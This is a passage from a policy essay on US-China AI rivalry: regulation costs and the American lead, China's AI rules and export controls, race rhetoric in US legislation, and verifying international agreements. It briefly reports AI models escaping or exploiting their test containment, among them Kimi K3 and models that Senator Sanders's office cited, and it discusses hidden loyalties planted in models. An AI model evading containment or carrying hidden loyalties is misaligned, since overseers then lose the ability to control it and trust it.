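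ChinaTalk's analysis distinguishes between rules that delay releases and rules that limit what goes into development. If a company kept a new model private for six extra months while continuing development, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh material, and the true gap might stay the same or grow. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. On IFP's scale, a 16-fold difference in compute corresponds to 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling, so halving American labs' compute would shorten the lead by about three months.

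Release delays have a drawback for concentration of power, because a company's managers would have sole access to its best model for longer unless evaluators and officials also had access.

### Heavier rules and smaller companies

Alexander accepts that much stricter rules could matter. If each rule added 10% to the cost of training, ten times his estimate, ten such rules would double that cost, halve the tenfold advantage and set the United States back by about five months. To erase the seven-month lead, rules would have to raise training costs to about two and a half times their present level.

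Chip exports could shrink the American lead more easily than regulation could. Alexander cites IFP's projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about 2. That drop from 10 to 2 equals a full year of growth in training compute, about 80 times the setback from a 2% rule. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it.

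Averages can also understate the burden on smaller companies. A fixed cost of $25 million is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 5% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, which Amodei says Anthropic supported to protect startups. But revenue is a poor measure of capability. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, so an American company like it would have been exempt while building models a few months behind the frontier.

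The objection is much stronger against rules for organisations that merely use AI. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Such rules might discourage small firms from using AI, and no advantage in training compute would make up for that. He thinks China's best hope is to deploy slightly weaker models faster in factories and drones, so he would worry more about these rules than about safety tests for a few giant developers.

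### If AI speeds up its own development

These conversions all assume steady progress. Amodei believes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If progress doubled in speed, a 2% cost would still lose a company the same amount of capability, and the company would make it up in half the time. But a 90-day wait would lose as much progress as six months did before. Self-improvement therefore barely changes Alexander's estimate for light rules but makes fixed waits lose much more progress, at the stage when they would do the most for safety.

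It could also make a lost lead easier to recover, because automated researchers run on chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so the American lab's research might be 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. At that rate, if the lab had given up three months of its lead, it could regain them in a little over three months of full-speed work.

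That recovery depends on keeping the work secret, and Parrack, like Aschenbrenner, thinks American labs are not ready to protect it from a determined state. The labs could use some of the waiting time to improve security, which might save more of the lead than the wait took away.

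## Whether China is racing for superintelligence, and whom its AI rules restrain

The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, and some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, but there is little public evidence that the government has put the country's resources behind building it first. People who worry about losing the American lead usually assume that China is trying to build superintelligence and would get there first if the United States slowed down. Those who assume this often treat these three claims as one.

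### What Beijing is planning for

In 2017 China's State Council, which is roughly its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. American intelligence agencies still use the date. Their 2026 threat assessment holds that China aims to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. (People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, an article in the Communist Party's own newspaper, calls the assessment "hysterical".)

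A country could become the most influential AI power without building superintelligence, though, and China's more recent plans are mostly about getting people to use AI. In its "AI+" guideline of August 2025, the State Council set targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, finds China strongest in applications such as robotics, self-driving cars and smart manufacturing.

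Chan, Smith and colleagues conclude in *Full Stack*, a RAND Corporation report, that Chinese policymakers are not focused on "winning the race to AGI" but want a resilient industry that raises productivity everywhere from factories and hospitals to government offices. Chan told a congressional committee much the same in April 2026, in testimony that the Brookings Institution published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. According to that testimony, China is racing instead to make models more efficient, get them adopted, and put them into physical machines.

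Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a Chinese race to superintelligence. They say China doesn't obviously talk or behave like a racer, "at any rate in public". A secret programme is possible, but it would need an enormous number of chips, and China is short of them.

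### Companies with larger ambitions

Some Chinese founders describe their AI goals in much the same way as their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence would be only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. A year later Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Only four Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters so far.

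Chinese companies have much less money and compute to pursue superintelligence than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it later said it would spend more. Scott Alexander estimates that training GPT-6 alone may have cost about $53 billion. The largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Huawei can't make enough AI computing equipment to meet Chinese demand.

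The best argument that outsiders underestimate China concerns recursive self-improvement. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke reports Zilan Qian's argument that many in the West don't realise how far along China is in this, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Chinese companies are also investing heavily in agents, which can act with little supervision and which a lab would need to automate its research. During a cybersecurity test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in the closed environment meant to contain it.

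Chinese companies and officials know where AI development could lead. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (Zhipu), recently said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe, which suggests that the company takes the technology seriously.

All this makes it unsafe to assume that China would be years behind if AI research became automated. But the evidence is about what companies are doing, and a company with big ambitions and too few chips is far from the national project Leopold Aschenbrenner described, which would come "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised.

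### Whether China lacks the will or the chips

China may have chosen different goals because it prefers them or because it lacks the means to pursue the American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives both reasons. Which one is more important matters a great deal for American policy. If Beijing would race but can't get the chips, export controls are preventing a race, and relaxing them could start one. If Beijing doesn't much want to race, tighter controls and talk of American dominance might persuade it that it has to.

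After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing told companies to hold off on buying them. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably take every good chip on offer. Beijing seems to have cared more about building a chip industry that Washington can't cut off, although it may also have been bargaining or worried about sabotage. Its choice slows Chinese AI in the short run but would make it much easier for China to enter a race later.

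The claim that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does goes well beyond the evidence. Planning on China never trying would be equally rash, because its companies are several months behind American ones and its government could change its mind faster than American officials could confirm that it had.

### What China's AI rules require

China has had binding national rules on particular uses of AI since 2022, and in 2026 it began to add rules about frontier models. American opponents of regulation sometimes talk as if China had no such rules.

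| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | Binding since March 2022 | Register algorithms that could sway public opinion; let users switch off personalised recommendations; don't use customers' habits to charge them unfair prices |
| Rules on synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | Binding since January 2023 | Verify users' identities; label material that could mislead people; tell users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
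| Interim measures on generative AI services | Binding since August 2023 | Use lawful training data; keep output in line with "core socialist values"; assess and register services that could sway public opinion |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Policy document from September 2026, not binding | Sets out risks, including loss of human control |
| Registration of technology exports | Binding since 16 October 2026 | Register before transferring or licensing listed AI technology abroad |
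| Export licences for frontier models | Draft from October 2026 | Get a licence before exporting the core technology of the strongest models |

Some of these rules protect ordinary people from companies. The 2022 rules require delivery platforms to design their algorithms so that drivers get proper pay and rest. The United States has no federal equivalent.

The 2023 measures on generative AI are the most important for chatbots. They forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and officials can make a provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. But they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab could therefore use its best model privately to speed up its own research without being subject to these measures. Forethought worries about hidden loyalties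 and exclusive access at this stage.

The new framework comes closer to this problem. It warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. Companies don't have to follow the framework, but binding rules may follow. *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (The Standard) reports that China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have also announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI. If that law covered models that companies use only internally, it could close the gap in the 2023 measures.

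Companies have also started to publish more about safety, though they published very little before. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

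So China does regulate AI, but it is harder to say what this implies about the burden of American rules. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite registration and censorship, which suggests that such requirements needn't be crippling. But those companies have also saved a lot of work by copying American models, and none of China's binding rules limits how powerful a model they may train.

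### The 2026 limits on frontier models

In July 2026 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss keeping their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, from foreigners. Officials also raised the possibility of making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. Beijing was considering closing off its models partly because of alarm about Anthropic's Mythos, an American model that most foreigners couldn't use.

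The commerce ministry published its proposals on 16 October. They would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. As ChinaTalk explains, a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or training methods if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese runs so far;
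- it had at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranked among the world's top ten in performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other respect.

(The Straits Times mentions a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", which regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public order.)

The third condition gives officials the most discretion, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings often disagree. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and exporters of open-source AI could get simplified procedures such as automatic licences. Foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a direct connection to the developer's servers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more control when the technology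 itself goes abroad, for instance when a model runs on foreign servers.

The ministry began requiring companies to register exports before the list was final. The requirement covers licensing, sales, and deals that would give a foreigner control of the technology. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. The new system would let Beijing stop a similar sale through export law. So far registration doesn't seem to have delayed open releases much, since DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed it by 22 October.

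These controls weaken one of Rendall and colleagues' reasons for thinking there is no race. China has begun to treat its best models as national assets, though still with nothing like the secrecy of a nuclear weapons programme. The ministry gives safety as its reason, including the need to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Safety and rivalry are hard to separate here, as they were when Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June.

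### Whom the rules restrain

China's AI rules are often, and fairly, cited as evidence that the country takes AI risk seriously. They are much weaker evidence that it limits concentration of power, because nearly all of them impose duties on companies and leave the state to judge compliance.

China's AI rules can stop a company from gaining power over society while giving the government more. A chief executive in China would find it hard to use a popular AI service to build an independent political following, because regulators know which algorithms could sway opinion, can inspect the training data, and can demand changes. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also an office of the Communist Party's central committee, so the information it gathers could help the party spread its own message. A rule that requires users of synthetic media to prove their identities also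 makes it easier to find whoever made an embarrassing video of a leader.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also applies to government bodies. They may handle personal data only within their legal powers, and they usually have to tell people about it unless doing so would obstruct their duties. When a government body breaks the law, in most cases a higher body or a regulator simply orders it to stop. This may restrain a careless local office, but it doesn't restrain the country's top leaders.

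In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused the government's terms, sued, and won in one court before losing in another. In China, courts don't accept suits over acts of state in national defence, and there is no independent legislature that could rewrite the rules afterwards. None of the measures in the table would forbid the Chinese army from having an AI workforce that obeyed Xi Jinping alone.

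The law-first programme would restrain governments as well as companies. China has many rules for AI companies but almost none for the state's own use of AI. An American law that only gave officials more control over AI companies would also fail to limit the government's own use of AI, though American courts and elections would make that failure less dangerous.

Proponents of the rivalry-first argument seem to have a weak case that China is bound to race, but their fear of what the Chinese government would do with superintelligence seems reasonable. China's AI rules do nothing to allay that fear, and the party's interest in controllable AI could even add to it. Thorbecke points out that officials in Beijing have little reason to let autonomous machines escape control if that threatens the party's hold on power. They would also have strong reason to want machines that reliably obey them.

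### How China answered the pacing proposal

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development, the *Global Times* accused him in an editorial of following a "Cold War playbook". Beijing Daily (北京日报), the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing municipal committee, carried the Chinese text under a headline accusing America's "tech right" of taking aim at Chinese AI, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026).

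The editorial says the proposal looks like a call to end "involution", a common Chinese word for exhausting competition that benefits nobody. It then says that Amodei first wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on distillation, and better protect models against theft. It describes his plan as taking China by the throat (卡脖子, the usual Chinese phrase for cutting off a critical technology), widening the gap, and only then offering conditional talks about slowing down together. It calls the plan hypocritical and short-sighted, and compares it to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance that excludes China.

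This summary of Amodei's plan is hostile but fairly accurate, since he does want to widen the lead before negotiating. The editorial also accepts that AI brings real dangers, including loss of control, and calls them a problem for all humanity. It argues that because China is such a large supplier of AI, excluding it would make an accident more likely and a slowdown pointless. MIRI's researchers, who want a treaty with China, would agree with much of that.

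The foreign ministry was more diplomatic. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that stoking fear, confrontation and cut-throat competition would only damage the global governance of AI, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. Three days after the editorial, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts in the *Global Times* who saw no real difference between Amodei and the American politicians who reject a moratorium, because in their view both sides want to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. If Chinese officials share this view, they have little reason to prefer either side.

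Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested on 17 September that American developers, with their massive computing power, may perceive risks that Chinese developers can't yet see. The Standard reported him as saying that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could perceive those risks too. He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its dangers, which some headlines left out. Huawei has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the equipment that faster development would need, though it already has more orders than it can fill.

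Amodei wants a larger lead so that the United States can negotiate from strength. But if Xu is right about what Chinese developers can perceive, the further behind they are, the longer they may take to believe there is anything to negotiate about. Warnings from a competitor who also wants to cut off their chip supply won't easily convince them.

They may not need to catch up to find out, however. A Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of losing human control were already present and measurable. The tests didn't require anyone to build a more powerful model, and Chinese officials and executives are more likely to trust the results than an essay by the head of Anthropic.

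## What the race argument has done to AI legislation

Even if China isn't racing to build superintelligence, American companies and politicians can say that it is and use the claim against laws they dislike. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks this has been the main use of race talk since the mid-2010s. It says the race lets AI companies describe any call for accountability as a danger to the nation, and makes them look too strategically important to fail. If so, rivalry does much of its harm by preventing laws from passing, so regulation and rivalry are not really competing explanations of concentrated power.

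The institute reports that companies cited the race with China to oppose a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a broad bill on AI accountability. It says they have since used the same argument to win government support, such as subsidies and direct investment.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, makes a similar case, and one of the four set out much of the evidence in Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and refer to it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that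 China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

Politicians in both parties describe AI as a competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing that May at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America "has to beat China" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked competition between countries.

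*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes this talk largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security, rather than to the companies. Transformer also accepts that some people who talk this way are sincere. But a sincere argument can defeat a law as easily as a cynical one, so for legislation the motive matters less than the argument's effect.

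### The federal record

One way to judge the race argument's effect on AI legislation is to ask what happened to each proposal and whether the outcome would have been different if nobody had mentioned China. Most of the federal proposals involve preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

| Measure | What it would do | How China came into it | What happened |
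|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Block state laws specifically about AI and put almost nothing in their place | Supporters said state laws would help China surge ahead | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Cut regulation, speed up data centres, discourage state rules, buy more AI for the government | The stated reason, from the first line | Became administration policy |
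| Preemption in the defence bill (November 2025) | Override state laws through a bill Congress had to pass | Trump warned that China would catch up | Congress left it out |
| Executive order on state laws (December 2025) | Sue states over their AI laws and withhold some broadband money | Part of the stated reason | In force, but cancels no state law by itself |
| White House recommendations (March 2026) | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Supporters cited American leadership | Congress has not enacted them |
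| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Require disclosure and audits, and block state laws on developing models for three years | One sponsor's reason for preemption | Split into smaller bills, none of them law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development | Sponsors would seek agreements abroad | Not passed |

### Congress and the state laws

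The race argument did not save the ten-year freeze on state AI laws, even though conditions favored it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate removed the freeze from a budget bill. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, was running advertisements about the AI race with China. The group's chief executive argued that uncoordinated state laws would give China an opportunity.

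The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. That failure had little to do with China. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the freeze, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Her draft law of March 2026 would protect both groups and override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026).

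House Republican leaders tried again that November, with a plan to attach preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The next day, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes and warned that China would otherwise catch up.

The defence act that Congress passed in December included measures against Chinese AI but did not preempt state AI laws, even though fear of China ought to count for most in a defence bill. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. That seems roughly true of measures against China. Legislators who wanted to look tough on Beijing could vote for those measures without also voting to shield American companies from California's AI laws.

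### Where the president could act alone

The race argument has had more success in the White House, which could act without a legislative vote. The AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and most of the rest is deregulation or help for the industry. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank, thinks the plan moved the United States away from a market-driven approach and closer to China's, with the government asserting influence over everything from chips to applications. This supports the AI Now Institute's claim about state support better than its claim about defeated laws.

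Even here, China's influence is easy to overstate. The Republican platform promised in 2024 to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said R1 proved that the president had been right, but the model can only have given the party a better reason for something it had already decided to do.

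The December 2025 order on state AI laws required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge them. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later the states were regulating AI more than before.

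The administration did help to stop one state bill on frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed a bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Such a letter carries weight with the president's own party whatever the stated reason, so party loyalty explains the result at least as well as fear of China does. Fiefia still won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

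Colorado is a less clear case. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a much weaker replacement before any court had ruled. The lawsuits probably helped bring about the change, but local businesses had objected to the 2024 act from the start, and the governor had doubts about it even when he signed it.

### China as a reason to regulate

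Fear of China can also lead politicians to restrict American companies. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

In November a scandal over an Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China set off a bipartisan push for tighter controls. Members of Congress want to put them in the next defence bill, and the House leaders of both parties have voiced support. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

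Nvidia argues that America wins the race by spreading its technology around the world, so "beat China" can justify either selling the chips or banning their sale. The AI Now Institute itself calls the race a "double-edged sword" for companies like Nvidia and Oracle, which lose customers to export controls. The institute's thesis fits the White House's treatment of Nvidia well but fits Congress less well. The administration cited the race when that helped the industry and was more relaxed about it when chip sales were at stake.

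### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year freeze, spent months looking for a Democrat who would back preemption. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and on 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that Trahan was moved by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, wanted the bill so that Americans would not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Competition with China was thus an argument for preemption, but the bill's new rules came from fear of the models themselves.

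Those rules would be stronger than anything the states have. Frontier developers would publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to regular audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and set minimum standards for them, with $100 million a year to do it. In exchange, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating" how anyone develops an AI model. Bullock calls this the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good.

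The audits are the part most relevant to concentrated power, because an auditor might find a hidden loyalty. But the draft doesn't make clear what happens if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate. It also protects whistleblowers only when they report a violation of federal law. An engineer whose chief executive ordered a hidden loyalty might have no violation to report, since no federal statute specifically forbids one.

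Industry, labour and civil-society groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

Procedural delays that had little to do with China also slowed the bill. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven pieces cleared the House Science Committee that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

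In November Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This would directly affect exclusive access, because a company could no longer use its best model to build a better one without outsiders learning about it. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

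### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Of the federal proposals here, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to addressing a coup. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the forbidden systems partly by whether they could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A company that built one would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. A new cabinet department would approve advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. (Since the department would answer to the president, it would be a weak safeguard against one who wanted such a system for himself.)

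Sanders's office justified the ban mainly by citing recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill addresses foreign competition by making a worldwide ban the aim of American policy, to be pursued through agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

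Sen. Bernie Sanders's superintelligence bill would probably have stalled even without competition with China, which is an obvious objection to a unilateral ban. The Republican Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### What the states passed anyway

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have required companies to test powerful models before releasing them. On a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opponents told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but gave a different reason, that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

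A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less: published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for certain whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, soon after Trump's order against state AI laws. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The race argument didn't prevent these laws, but it may have weakened them if legislators learned from the campaign against SB 1047 to ask only for disclosure. Ordinary lobbying about costs could have had the same effect.

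All three laws mainly require disclosure. Bullock considers their transparency rules substantially identical, and finds that a company can comply with California's by publishing very little, as xAI does with a bare, general document. New York gives its financial regulator some power to write more detailed rules. Illinois adds independent audits, but companies pay their own auditors and the law sets few requirements for what an audit must include, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by demanding as little as possible of the companies.

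The laws touch the routes to concentrated power only at the edges:

- **Exclusive access:** California requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Officials might learn that a company had a dangerous model before the public did, but they couldn't make it share the model with anyone.
- **Hidden loyalties:** An Illinois auditor could look for one, but the law doesn't specifically ask for it. Whistleblower protection might help more, if an engineer thought the order dangerous enough to report.
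- **An AI workforce loyal to one leader:** None of the laws deals with this, and no state could tell the Pentagon how to command its weapons.

The gaps in AI legislation are poor evidence that the race argument defeated laws against concentrated power, because legislators have proposed few such laws. Their bills on frontier AI mostly address accidents, cyberattacks and biological weapons. One of the few bills that would limit concentrated power is a bill to close the data-broker loophole. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Its opponents talked mainly about what investigators and intelligence agencies would lose, and much less about the AI race.

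### Lobbying and the midterms

The industry's main election fund, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its stated aims included opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. But Public First, which wants stricter regulation and is funded partly by Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

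The two funds opposed each other in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a state AI law, won seats in November with Public First's help.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. But many of the industry fund's candidates were in safe seats, so its record is weak evidence of its influence. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the AI funds' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Individual donors gave far more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts contributions from Marc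 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those from Brockman and his wife at $50 million.

The money didn't win public sympathy. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, in a generally strong year for the party.

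From January, an argument that mainly persuades Republicans will matter less in the House. It could still matter in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes and Democrats are four short. Trump can also veto whatever passes, and neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override him. But if Republican senators block an AI bill, it will be hard to tell whether their reason was rivalry with China, their donors or a dislike of regulating business.

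### Europe's delay

The European Union has also combined lighter regulation with state support, and ordinary worries about competitiveness were enough to prompt this without a race for superintelligence. The EU builds hardly any of the leading models, yet in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that simpler rules would help European companies compete. The AI Now Institute notes that the Commission had already announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI.

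American companies can make similar arguments if talk of China stops persuading lawmakers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

The Commission left largely unchanged the AI Act's duties on developers of the most powerful models, which had applied since August 2025. In America, too, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois survived, while Colorado's law on organisations that use AI gave way in 2026. The rules that gave way affect thousands of ordinary businesses, which have many reasons to object that don't involve China. If fear of losing the race were deciding these outcomes, the frontier laws would probably have gone first,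 since they apply to the companies said to be racing. Utah's failed bill is an exception, and the surviving laws may have lasted partly because they require so little.

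## Whether an agreement could be verified, and what has been agreed so far

A government can use its courts and police to enforce AI laws at home, but not in another great power. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to check for itself whether the other was complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors.

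Checks on an agreement don't have to be perfect if both sides would rather keep it than race. Each side only has to think it likely enough that the other is holding back. But a country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into establishing what a country's declared data centres are doing and confirming that it has no secret ones.

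Most proposals concentrate on chips and data centres, because an algorithm fits on a memory stick and a frontier data centre doesn't. The main methods differ a good deal in what they can show and in how ready they are:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns each new chip and where it should be | Chips sold before the register began | Not yet, but needs no new science |
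| Remote location checks | Whether a declared chip is where its owner says | Chips nobody declared | Not yet, but close |
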